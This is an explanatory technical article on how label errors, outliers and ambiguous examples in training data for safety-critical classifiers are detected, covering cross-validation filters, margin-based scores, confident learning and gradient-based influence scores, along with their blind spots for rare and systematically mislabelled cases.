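# Finding mislabelled, outlier and ambiguous training examples for safety-critical classifiers: how the checks work and what they miss

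## What can be wrong with a training example, and when does it endanger people?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect examples, people or software label each example with its class, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model can then classify inputs that were not in its training data. Nobody writes code that describes what a pedestrian, for example, looks like. Instead, the data encode the requirements, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to gather evidence that learned components are safe. A fault in the data is therefore a fault in the requirements.

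A safety-critical classifier is one whose wrong answers can lead to injury or death. Ashmore and colleagues remark that the owner of a smart camera can delete an out-of-focus picture, but nobody can undo a comparable error in a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car. In *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications*, Bakhshi Germi (2024) names three faults in training data that matter for such uses: label noise (wrong labels), outlier data, and domain shift (a mismatch between the training images and the conditions of use). Domain shift is a property of a whole dataset, whereas wrong labels and outliers occur in single examples, as does ambiguity.

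### Three conditions

Take a pedestrian detector in a car. Much simplified, it receives small cut-outs from a camera image and assigns each to one of four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or background. (A real detector must also locate the objects, and its training data may lack any marking for some of them, a problem with its own checks.)

If a cut-out plainly shows a woman crossing the road in daylight but its recorded label is "background", that is a label error. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defines such errors as observed labels that do not represent the true class, which works well as long as everyone agrees what the true class is. For safety work, it is more useful to define a label error as a recorded label that differs from the one the labelling rules, correctly applied, would give. For example, labelling a person pushing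 a bicycle as a "cyclist" is an error if the rules count that person as a pedestrian, but correct if they count that person as a cyclist.

Another cut-out shows a man in a wheelchair at night, half behind an umbrella, with the correct label "pedestrian". It is an outlier, an example far from the rest of the data, or from the rest of its class, under some stated measure of distance. Outliers include both rare but genuine cases and corrupted inputs, and the two can be equally far from the other examples. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish a fly on the camera lens from a cracked lens. The fly is part of the ordinary environment, so the data should include such images, whereas the crack is a system failure, and developers have to decide separately how the model should handle it. Their survey also describes small, isolated regions of the input space that contain a single class, and lists finding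 them as an open problem.

Another cut-out shows a dark shape eighty metres away that might be someone walking or riding. This example is ambiguous because the input does not settle the class, and competent annotators disagree. No labelling rule can supply the missing detail. Ashmore and colleagues raise a slightly different problem when they ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. That picture may be perfectly sharp, and adding a sentence to the labelling rules would settle the disagreement.

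When a disagreement about a label cannot be resolved, a dataset can still record it. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) showed every object to at least 11 annotators, who could also answer "can't solve", and turned their answers into a soft label, a probability for each class. If seven of 11 people choose pedestrian and four choose cyclist, the soft label is 0.64 and 0.36. The boundary between an ambiguous example and an error is then partly a choice. In an earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), the same group searched 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, for overlooked pedestrians. The number of errors they found ranged from 4% to 76% of the 896 original pedestrian annotations, depending on how much agreement they required and how small an object they counted.

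One example can meet two of these conditions. The man in the wheelchair is an outlier, and he is also mislabelled if his label is "background". If the distant shape is labelled "vehicle", it is both mislabelled and ambiguous, because "vehicle" is wrong but nobody can tell which of the other classes is right.

It matters which condition a reviewer has found, because the remedies pull in different directions:

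- A wrong label needs correcting.
- A rare, correct example needs keeping, and is a reason to go out and collect more like it.
- A corrupted input needs a repair, or removal, and someone should find out how it got in.
- An ambiguous example needs more opinions, a soft label or a clearer rule.

If a reviewer deletes a wheelchair picture because it looks odd, the training set may have no others. Not all checks try to tell mislabelled, outlier and ambiguous examples apart. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), which proposes a check for medical images, assumes that each image has a single assigned label and does not address disagreement between annotators.

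### Kinds of label error

Researchers describe label errors with T(i, j), the probability that an example whose correct class is i has the recorded label j.

With *symmetric* errors, every wrong class is equally likely. If there are K classes and a share ε of labels is wrong, then T(i, i) = 1 − ε and T(i, j) = ε/(K − 1) for every other class. In the four-class detector with ε = 6%, a pedestrian is labelled correctly 94% of the time and as a cyclist, a vehicle or background 2% of the time each. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) says this pattern is unlikely to represent a realistic scenario but is the main baseline for experiments. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses symmetric errors because they are controlled and allow a fair comparison between methods. Much of the published evidence on checks therefore concerns a kind of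 error that annotators rarely make.

*Pairwise* errors give examples of one class the label of one particular similar class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a dog, which people are more likely to confuse with a cat than with a fish, and uses "pair noise" only for cases where just one wrong label is possible. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) uses the standard example of trucks labelled as automobiles in low-resolution images. In the detector, the 6% of pedestrians that are mislabelled would all be labelled as cyclists.

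Neither pattern accounts for the picture itself. When errors *depend on the individual example*, the chance of a mistake varies with what the annotator sees, perhaps 1% for a pedestrian in sunlight and 20% for one in rain at dusk. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) predicts this pattern in practice wherever the evidence is unclear, such as a blurry image or contradictory biomarkers in a cancer patient.

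*Systematic* errors give the same wrong label to a recognisable kind of example. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, imagine an annotator sorting pictures of cats and dogs who marks every poodle as a cat. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, write η(g) for the error rate of a subgroup g and π(g) for its share of the data. The error rate of the whole dataset is the sum of π(g) × η(g) over all subgroups, so a high error rate in a small subgroup is easy to overlook in a summary. Suppose that people on scooters make up 0.5% of the cut-outs, that all of them are labelled "vehicle", and that all other labels are right. The error rate of the whole dataset is then only 0.5%, although it is 100% for people on scooters.

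Some examples have a true class that is not on the list of labels, which the 2020 survey on noisy labels calls open-set noise. If the labels are pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and background, a horse on the road has no correct label unless somebody has written a rule for animals.

### Where label errors come from

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) attributes noisy labels to human error, ambiguity in the data and automated labelling. The fullest account from a safety-critical industry is *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), which covers car perception systems. The researchers interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker, its suppliers and an annotation firm. They coded about 50 hours of transcripts, dropped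 any problem mentioned three times or fewer, and identified 18 types of annotation error.

| Dimension | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; inaccurate bounding box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias-driven errors |
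| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; poor hand-offs between teams; limited review and logging; no common standards; misaligned annotations across sensors |

The list mixes faults with their causes. A reviewer can see a wrong class by looking at an example, but has to look at how a company works to see a missing feedback loop. The mixture is still useful for tracing where errors come from.

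Some errors are slips. A tired annotator confuses a van with a truck, and the next annotator labels the same vehicle correctly. Others come from the labelling rules. One annotation expert objected to 140-page guidelines, which nobody can hold in mind, and a researcher recalled that nobody had settled whether a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Another interviewee had worked with a class list from the United States that had no entry for trams. Annotators also make errors when they lack information, because the image is too dark, the carmaker's requirements reach them incomplete after passing through several firms, or they don't know what the labels are for. Automatic labelling, in which software proposes a label and a person confirms it, is another source of errors because, in one interviewee's words, "annotators over-trusted tool outputs".

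The causes leave different patterns behind. Slips scatter. A vague rule, once an annotation team has settled on its own reading of it, produces the same wrong label every time the case comes up, and so does a labelling tool with a blind spot. One interviewee described whole subsets with systematically wrong labels and gave red cars as the example. The same thing happens far from the road. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, found frequent errors that recur in the same direction throughout the dataset, and traced them to category boundaries that nobody had ever specified. (Such errors are also hard for software to detect, since a model trained on them learns the wrong convention.)

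Saeeda and colleagues then showed their list to four practitioners: a safety expert at a carmaker, a machine-learning engineer at a large supplier, and two people from smaller suppliers. The safety expert likened it to a "failure-mode catalogue", a table engineers use to work through the ways a part can fail. The practitioners said that systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases do the most damage. This is the judgement of four people, and the study's frequency counts record how often interviewees mentioned a problem, not how often it occurs in a dataset. Still, the experiments on concentrated errors give good reason to think the practitioners were right about systematic mislabelling.

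### Why average accuracy hides danger

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 cut-outs, 50 of which show people on scooters. A model that fails on all 50 and gets everything else right scores 99.5%. Ashmore and colleagues warn that plain accuracy may be insufficient when some classes are much rarer than others, and the same applies to rare kinds of case within a class. If the same annotators labelled the test set under the same mistaken reading of the rules, the model's 50 failures match the recorded labels and it scores 100%. Pickler and colleagues note more generally that an assessment based on biased labels can inherit the bias.

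The harm done by a given number of wrong labels depends heavily on how they are distributed among the examples. Drory and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they changed 20% of the training labels at random, the trained network still reached about 100% accuracy. When they instead changed 20% by choosing clusters of similar images and giving all the images in each cluster the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80%.

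Their explanation is that a network's answer tends to follow the most common label among the training examples nearest to the new input. Suppose a random 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are replaced with labels drawn evenly from all ten classes, so that a tenth of the replacements happen to be right. Among 50 neighbouring images of a "3", about 41 will still be labelled "3", and each of the nine other digits will appear about once. In a cluster where every label has changed, none of the neighbours has the correct label, so the model should fail on roughly the same share of inputs as the share of changed labels, and it did. The explanation also predicts how many random errors a network can tolerate. Symmetric errors caused a noticeable drop in accuracy only as they approached 90% of the labels, while pairwise errors did so at around 50%, when the wrong label starts to outnumber the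 right one. The researchers offer the nearest-neighbour explanation as a first approximation, and digits are easy to classify.

According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, label errors do the most harm far from the true boundary between classes, among cases that ought to be clear, because they create a false boundary there. Errors in these areas create a false boundary at much lower error rates than evenly spread errors do.

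In a more recent experiment, Jo and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 184 landbirds appear over water and only 56 waterbirds over land. The researchers trained models with KNN-RAD, an existing method that first corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples, and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

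| Labels changed | Approximate number | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.0% |
| 20% of all labels, at random | 959 | 74.7% |
| 30% of labels in the two rare groups only | 72 | 72.6% |
| 60% of labels in the two rare groups only | 144 | 7.5% |

In a dataset of bird pictures, 72 wrong labels concentrated in rare groups did as much damage as 959 scattered ones. With 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the dataset, most examples in those groups were mislabelled and the model failed on them almost completely. These figures reflect a particular correction method as well as the errors themselves. The researchers' own method still reached 78.3% at the worst setting, but it used a validation set with clean labels that also recorded each photograph's group, so somebody had to know beforehand which kinds of case were at risk.

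For the pedestrian detector, a few hundred labelling errors spread over a large dataset may do very little. If the same number fall on people with scooters, or on wheelchair users at night, they can teach the model to fail on those people. The type of error also matters. If the detector distinguishes trucks from vans, labelling a truck as a van would rarely hurt anyone, but labelling a pedestrian as background could lead the car not to brake for someone.

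### Checking before training, and how to score a check

Builders would like to find these examples before they train the model they will deploy. Many checks do this by training an auxiliary model, which is used only to inspect the data. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) notes that two of the most prominent checks, confident learning and area under the margin, train auxiliary models on the faulty dataset. The auxiliary model therefore learns from the same wrong labels it is supposed to find.

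A check normally gives every example a score and flags the highest-scoring ones for people to review. The *review budget*, the share of the dataset that people can re-examine, limits how many it may flag. Suppose 10,000 cut-outs contain 300 wrong labels, and the budget is 5%, or 500 cut-outs.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 290 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 9,410 | 9,500 |
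| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are truly wrong, here 210/500 or 42%. The builders can use it to see how much of the reviewers' time goes on real errors. *Recall* is the share of truly wrong examples that the check flags, 210/300 or 70%. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share it fails to flag, 90/300 or 30%. The miss rate matters most for safety because missed errors are used to train the deployed model, whereas a needless flag only takes up a minute of a reviewer's time.

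A larger budget raises recall and usually lowers precision, so two checks can be compared only at the same budget. Pickler and colleagues set the budget at the dataset's error rate, which in this example means 300 flags. The number of flagged examples then equals the number of wrong ones, so precision equals recall and the miss rate alone describes the result. This is convenient for comparing methods on data whose errors the researchers already know, but a builder with a new dataset does not know the error rate and sets the budget by what reviewers cost.

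A miss rate is an average, so it can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose 60 of the 300 wrong labels belong to people on scooters, and all 60 are among the 90 that the check missed. The check's recall is 70% across the dataset but zero for people on scooters. Reviewers can correct every error the check found, reducing the number of wrong labels by 70%, and still leave the detector no better at detecting people on scooters.

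## How can a model's own predictions reveal wrong labels?

A classifier trained on most of a dataset can predict labels for the examples left out of its training. When a prediction differs from the recorded label, at least one of the two is wrong, and a person can look at the example to find out which.

The idea dates back to at least 1972, when Wilson ran a nearest-neighbour classifier over a training set and kept only the examples it classified correctly. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, describe a version that works with any learning algorithm. They had tried it on satellite data as early as 1996.

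### Filtering by cross-validation

To check the labels, the builders split the training set into equal parts, or folds. They train a classifier on all folds but one, use it to classify the examples in the remaining fold, and repeat this until every fold has had its turn. Every example then has an out-of-sample prediction, which is a prediction by a model that was not trained on that example. This matters because a model can memorise the labels of its own training examples, and if it memorises a wrong label, its prediction will match that label and the check will miss the error.

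Brodley and Friedl used four folds and three kinds of classifier: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear machine, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's features. Different algorithms make different mistakes, so a label is more likely to be wrong if all three contradict it than if only one does. A majority filter flags an example when more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, and a consensus filter flags it only when all of them do.

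The consensus filter flags fewer correct labels than the majority filter but misses more wrong ones. Suppose each of the three classifiers contradicts a correct label 20% of the time and agrees with a wrong label 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority filter then flags a correct label with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, and misses a wrong label equally often. The consensus filter flags a correct label with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, but it misses a wrong label whenever at least one classifier agrees with that label, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

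In one experiment, on satellite data labelled by vegetation type, the researchers changed labels only between classes that an expert said people confuse.

| Labels changed | Majority filter: wrong labels missed | Majority filter: correct labels flagged | Consensus filter: wrong labels missed | Consensus filter: correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| 14.2% | 18% | 20% | 42% | 7% |
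| 29.4% | 37% | 29% | 66% | 10% |

Both filters miss more errors as the error rate rises, because the classifiers learn from the same faulty labels. On credit-card applications, where experts often disagree about borderline cases, the consensus filter missed 47% of the planted errors at the lowest error rate. The researchers counted only the errors they had planted, so some of the flagged labels they treated as correct may have been wrong. Brodley and Friedl discarded flagged examples automatically, so each needless flag removed a correctly labelled example. This favours the consensus filter when data are scarce. If people review the flags instead, a needless flag does little harm and the majority filter is the better choice.

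Brodley and Friedl's most worrying result comes from records of bush fires in north-west Victoria, Australia, which rate each day from 1 (no fire) to 8 (the most severe). Even before the researchers added any label errors, the majority filter cut the training examples in classes 2 to 8 from 972 to an average of 49. Of the 16 examples in the two most severe classes, it kept an average of 0.1. Filtering made the classifier more accurate, but the classifier heavily favoured "no fire", which is correct on roughly 70% of days. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not separate the severity classes, or that the ratings were too subjective. Either way, someone who checked only average accuracy would have thought the filter helped, although it removed nearly every dangerous case.

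### Measuring disagreement

Newer checks usually train one neural network and record its outputs as training goes on. Pickler and colleagues sort these checks by three choices:

- whether the model that scores an example had that example in its training data (in-sample) or not (out-of-sample);
- how the check measures disagreement between the model's output and the recorded label;
- how it combines the measurements from successive epochs, the passes that training makes through the data.

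The measure of disagreement starts from the network's raw scores, called logits. For an input, the network produces one logit z_k for each class k, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Cross-entropy*, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded class y:

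cross-entropy = −log p_y

The *logit margin* compares the recorded class with its strongest rival:

logit margin = (largest z_k among the other classes) − z_y

If a model's logits for pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle are 2, 5 and 1, and the recorded label is "pedestrian", the highest-scoring other class is cyclist and the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. A positive margin means the model predicts a different class from the label. The probability of "pedestrian" is 0.0466 and the cross-entropy is 3.07. If the label were "cyclist", the margin would be 2 − 5 = −3.

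These measures can rank the same examples differently. If a detector has four classes, it might give one image a probability of 0.25 for each class, and another image 0.25 for the recorded class, 0.73 for one rival and 0.01 for each of the other two. The cross-entropy is 1.39 for both images because it depends only on the recorded class's probability. The margin is 0 for the first image and 1.07 for the second, so only the margin shows that the model favours a different class for the second image and no class for the first. Pickler and colleagues found that the margin's advantage was largest for pairwise errors and smaller for symmetric ones. The cross-validated filters use a cruder measure, which records whether the model's top class differs from the label but not by how much.

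### Why the early epochs carry the signal

Networks tend to fit labels that follow a common pattern before they memorise wrong ones. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, and each example pushes them towards making its own label more probable. A pedestrian labelled "cyclist" pushes against thousands of similar images that are correctly labelled, so for much of training the network still gives it a high pedestrian score. The network can eventually fit the wrong label too, by picking up details peculiar to that image. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a tension between memorisation and generalisation, and notes that large networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels.

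By the end of training, a model may predict the given label for a training example even if it predicted a different one earlier. The invented logit margins below illustrate this over five epochs for three images labelled "cyclist".

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cyclist | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −3.4 |
| Unusual cyclist | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1.4 |
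| Pedestrian | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 1.0 |

The unusual cyclist and the mislabelled pedestrian both have a margin of −4 at epoch 5, so a check that used only that epoch could not distinguish them. Their average margins across epochs differ clearly.

Pleiss and colleagues call this average the *area under the margin*. They define the margin with the opposite sign, as the recorded class's logit minus the largest other logit, so a low value suggests a wrong label and the mislabelled pedestrian would score −1.0.

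A ranking still needs a cut-off, and zero does not always work. When the researchers mislabelled 40% of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative area under the margin. They therefore set the cut-off using examples that are certain to be mislabelled. From a dataset of N examples in c classes, they pick N/(c + 1) at random and assign them to an invented extra class. With 10,000 cut-outs and four classes, that makes 2,000 "threshold samples". The images in the invented class have no visible feature in common, so the network can fit them only by memorising them, and their scores show what to expect from a memorised label. The check flags every other example that scores no higher than the 99th percentile of the threshold samples. A second run with different threshold samples checks the 2,000 images used in the first.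 Each run stops before the first reduction of the learning rate (the size of the training steps), roughly halfway through a normal training run, so the two together take about as much computation as training the classifier once.

When Pleiss and colleagues added symmetric label errors at high rates, precision and recall for detecting them were consistently 90% or more. Every method they compared did worst on datasets with many classes and few errors. This is a drawback for safety work, where a carefully labelled dataset should have few errors.

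The method also relies on similar images having correct labels. If annotators label all scooter riders "vehicle", each wrong label is reinforced by many others like it, and the conflict that the score measures doesn't arise. Pickler and colleagues found an extreme case in Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real label errors. One class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on it than picking images at random.

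### Combining epochs, and whether to hold examples out

An average of the margins over all epochs is one way to combine them. Pickler and colleagues propose another, which first averages the probabilities and then takes the margin between their logarithms:

score = log(largest average probability among the other classes) − log(average probability of the recorded class)

The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes, so this is the logit margin of an averaged prediction. One epoch with extreme logits can dominate an average of margins, but it has limited influence on an average of probabilities because no probability can exceed one. The table compares this score with some older methods, including Co-teaching, in which two networks each select low-loss training examples for the other, and dataset cartography, which maps examples by how confident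 the model is in their labels and how much that confidence varies.

| Method | Model trained on the example? | Measure of disagreement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated filter | No | Top class differs from label | Final model; vote among algorithms |
| Co-teaching | Yes | Cross-entropy | Latest epoch only |
| Dataset cartography | Yes | Probability of recorded class | Average probability |
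| Area under the margin | Yes | Logit margin | Average margin |
| Margin of average probabilities | Yes | Logit margin | Average probability, then margin |

Pickler and colleagues tested these and other combinations in 17 settings, using image and tabular data. No method was best in every setting, but the margin of average probabilities was always near the top. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, with 20% pairwise errors, it missed 6.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 8.3% for the average margin and 11.7% for the margin at the last epoch. The researchers proposed this method themselves, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. There is stronger evidence that averaging across epochs works better than using only the last one, since the older methods in their comparison show the same advantage.

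More surprisingly, they found that cross-validation made detection worse in most settings, even though its out-of-sample predictions are meant to stop memorisation from hiding errors. On the same CIFAR-10 task, the average margin missed 18.7% of wrong labels with cross-validation and 8.3% without. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Each fold's model has less data to learn from, and the models may differ in confidence, which would distort a ranking that mixes their scores. Cross-validation also multiplies the compute needed, because it trains one model per fold.

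Cross-validation helped when a network had already memorised many wrong labels and the check used only the last epoch. On sensor readings of human activities, it reduced the share of wrong labels missed from 31.8% to 25.7%. Averaging over epochs without cross-validation reduced that share to 7.7%. For builders who can record outputs during training, averaging seems to protect better against memorisation and take less computation.

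### Loss histories in medical images and surgical video

Several methods published in 2026 use the shape of an example's training history as well as its average. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026), designed for classifying diseases, records each image's cross-entropy after every epoch and summarises the sequence with six features, including the average over all epochs, the average over the first few, the point of steepest fall, and the average before that fall. Correctly labelled images tend to have similar downward curves, so an unusual curve is a reason to suspect the label.

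*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* tracks the entropy of a model's predictions during training, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the classes. Entropy falls steadily for correctly labelled images but stays relatively high for mislabelled ones. The method sums the signed entropy over training, so the final score reflects both the size of the entropy and its trend.

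In video, neighbouring frames look almost alike, and an annotator who mistakes one step of an operation for another mislabels a whole run of them. A model trained on those frames would find plenty of support for the wrong label. Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, therefore train on one set of videos and audit another. They save the model after each of 200 epochs, apply every saved version to the new video, and average the cross-entropy of each frame's label:

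cumulative sample loss = (1/E) Σ_e loss of the frame's label under version e, where E is the number of saved versions

They tested this on Cholec80, a set of 80 recordings of gallbladder operations in which every frame is labelled with one of seven surgical phases. In ten test videos they gave stretches of frames the wrong phase label, and in ten others they swapped the labels of two neighbouring phases. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled frame scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

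| Score and model | Wrong phase | Swapped phases |
|---|---|---|
| Last version only, model that takes in the whole sequence | 81.8% | 44.6% |
| Average over versions, model that takes in the whole sequence | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Average over versions, model that takes in one frame at a time | 98.4% | 48.1% |

Averaging helps here even though the model never trained on the audited frames, so its benefit cannot come only from overcoming memorisation of their labels. Alwis and colleagues suggest that a fully trained model can become overconfident and less sensitive to subtle mismatches. The comparison of the two models may be more useful to a builder, because it shows that a check can only find errors that conflict with something its auxiliary model can learn. A network that processes single frames is excellent at finding a wrong phase but useless at finding a wrong order, because its input contains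 no information about order.

When the researchers introduced errors into 20% of the method's training videos, its AUC for wrong phases fell only from 92.0% to 90.4%. It did much worse on videos of people preparing food and drinks, where the AUC ranged from 57% to 70%. The surgical errors were all artificial, and Alwis and colleagues warn that rare events and unusual but genuine ways of doing a procedure can also raise the loss. Nobody should delete such frames from surgical data because of their score alone.

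### Confident learning

The methods so far produce a ranking, but confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong and which classes annotators mistake for which others. The method (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*) needs only the recorded labels and out-of-sample probabilities, so it works with any classifier that produces probabilities. In a simple two-class example, annotators have labelled 1,400 images, 1,000 as "pedestrian" and 400 as "cyclist".

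**Out-of-sample probabilities.** The builders use cross-validation, with four folds in the original experiments, to obtain each image's probability for each class.

**Each class has its own threshold.** The threshold t_j is the average probability that the model gives class j across the images labelled j. If the model gives "pedestrian" an average probability of 0.80 on images labelled "pedestrian", and "cyclist" an average of 0.70 on images labelled "cyclist", the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.70. If the model is overconfident about one class, that class's threshold rises, which keeps images of other classes from being counted in it.

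**The count matrix.** An image labelled i counts as a member of class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts for the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, it does not count at all. Two pedestrians whom annotators have labelled "cyclist" show what this means in practice. One has a pedestrian probability of 0.85, which is above 0.80, so the method counts it as a pedestrian and flags it. The other has a pedestrian probability of 0.75 and a cyclist probability of 0.25. Both are below their thresholds, so the method leaves the image out of the count and misses the error, although the model considers "pedestrian" three times as likely as the recorded label. Counting all 1,400 images might give this matrix:

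| | Counted as pedestrian | Counted as cyclist | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "pedestrian" | 570 | 30 | 400 |
| Labelled "cyclist" | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The method next estimates the joint distribution of recorded and true labels, which is the share of the dataset with each combination of the two. It assumes that, for each recorded label, the images it did not count divide between the true classes in the same proportions as those it did. It therefore scales each row up to the full number of images with that label, which turns 570 and 30 into 950 and 50, and 40 and 160 into 80 and 320. Dividing these by the total of 1,400 images gives the estimated shares. An estimated 50 + 80 = 130 labels are wrong, or 9.3%.

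**Pruning.** Northcutt and colleagues offer five rules for turning these numbers into flags:

- Flag every image whose most probable class differs from its label. This simple baseline ignores the thresholds, and would catch both mislabelled pedestrians.
- Flag the images in the off-diagonal cells of the count matrix, here 30 + 40 = 70. This is the default rule.
- *Prune by class*: for each label, flag as many images as the joint distribution estimates to be wrong, starting with those whose recorded class has the lowest probability. Here that means 50 images labelled "pedestrian" and 80 labelled "cyclist".
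- *Prune by noise rate*: do the same for each pair of classes, starting with the images for which the probability of the suspected class exceeds that of the recorded class by the most. With only two classes, this selects the same images as pruning by class.
- Flag only the images selected by both pruning by class and pruning by noise rate.

The choice of rule can determine whether a particular error is found. The default rule misses the pedestrian mislabelled "cyclist" when the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.75. Pruning by class may catch it, because a cyclist probability of 0.25 is low for an image labelled "cyclist".

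### When confident learning is exact, and how it fails

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the count matrix identifies all the wrong labels and no correct ones. Every example must have one true class, and each labelling mistake must be equally likely for all examples of a class. A simple version of the theorem also requires ideal probabilities, meaning that the model's output for each image matches the true rates at which annotators give each label to images of its class. True pedestrians must also be more likely to be labelled "pedestrian" than anything else, and more likely to get that label than members of any other class are.

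The stronger version allows the model's probabilities to be wrong for every image, as long as the errors are uniformly distributed over a range too narrow to move any probability across its class's threshold. It also requires that no image reach the thresholds of two classes at once. Its condition on labels is weaker. Images that truly belong to a class must still be more likely to receive that class's label than images from other classes are, but it need not be the label they receive most often.

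These conditions are hard to meet in a safety-critical dataset. Northcutt and colleagues defend the assumption that labelling mistakes depend only on an image's true class with an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The example shows that class matters, but not that nothing else does. The assumption fails if annotators mislabel pedestrians more often in rain at dusk than in sunlight. The theorem's ideal model would also give every image of a pedestrian the same probabilities, whether the image was sharp or blurred, which real networks do not do.

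An appendix to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes two ways the method fails. The model's predicted probability for a class is p* + ε, where p* is the ideal probability and ε is the model's error.

*The probability of the true class is too low.* If ε < t_j − p* for the true class j, the prediction is below the threshold and the method does not count the image under its true class. If the ideal probability for the missed pedestrian is 0.90, the error can be no lower than 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The model's error was 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, so the method missed the wrong label.

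*The probability of some other class is too high.* If ε ≥ t_k − p* for a class k that is not the true one, the method can count the image under k. It then misses the error if k is the recorded label, or flags the image needlessly if the recorded label is correct. The researchers found likely cases among flagged images whose labels human reviewers upheld. These include a close crop of part of an old sewing machine, and an image labelled as an aeroplane that shows a runway from inside a cockpit.

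Both failures are more likely for unusual examples. The pedestrian threshold is an average over all examples with that label, most of which show ordinary walkers in plain view. A model may never give a wheelchair user at night a pedestrian probability of 0.80. If annotators have labelled that person "cyclist", the default rule will miss the error. If the label is correct but the model gives another class a high probability, the rule will flag a valuable example as a mistake.

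In their benchmark, Pickler and colleagues ran confident learning on CIFAR-10 with 20% random pairwise errors and let its default rule choose the number of flags. It missed about 16% of the wrong labels, while the margin of average probabilities missed about 3% with the same number of flags. Random pairwise errors depend only on the class, as the theorem assumes, so the misses must come from the model's probabilities. Even the margin at the last epoch of a single training run beat confident learning in nearly all settings. Confident learning is still useful for its estimate of the joint distribution, which can show a builder that annotators are confusing two particular classes and that the labelling rules may need another look.

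*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) aims to raise confident learning's recall by using the network's intermediate features instead of its final probabilities. The method assumes that these features still separate the true classes when the network's predictions have become unreliable. It reduces the features to a few dimensions, then applies simple statistical models because they have little capacity to overfit the wrong labels. It found a larger share of the mislabelled examples than confident learning did across a range of datasets and networks.

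### Scores from gradients

Another family of checks estimates how a training example affects the model. Influence functions, a technique from classical statistics, approximate what would happen if the builders removed one example and trained again, without the expense of doing it. For a training example z and a test example z_t, the formula is

I(z, z_t) = −∇ℓ(z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives how fast that loss changes with each parameter, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. With n training examples, I(z, z_t)/n approximates, up to sign, how much the loss on z_t would change if z were removed. A check for label errors can use the same example as both z and z_t. If removing an example would greatly increase its own loss, little else in the dataset supports its label.

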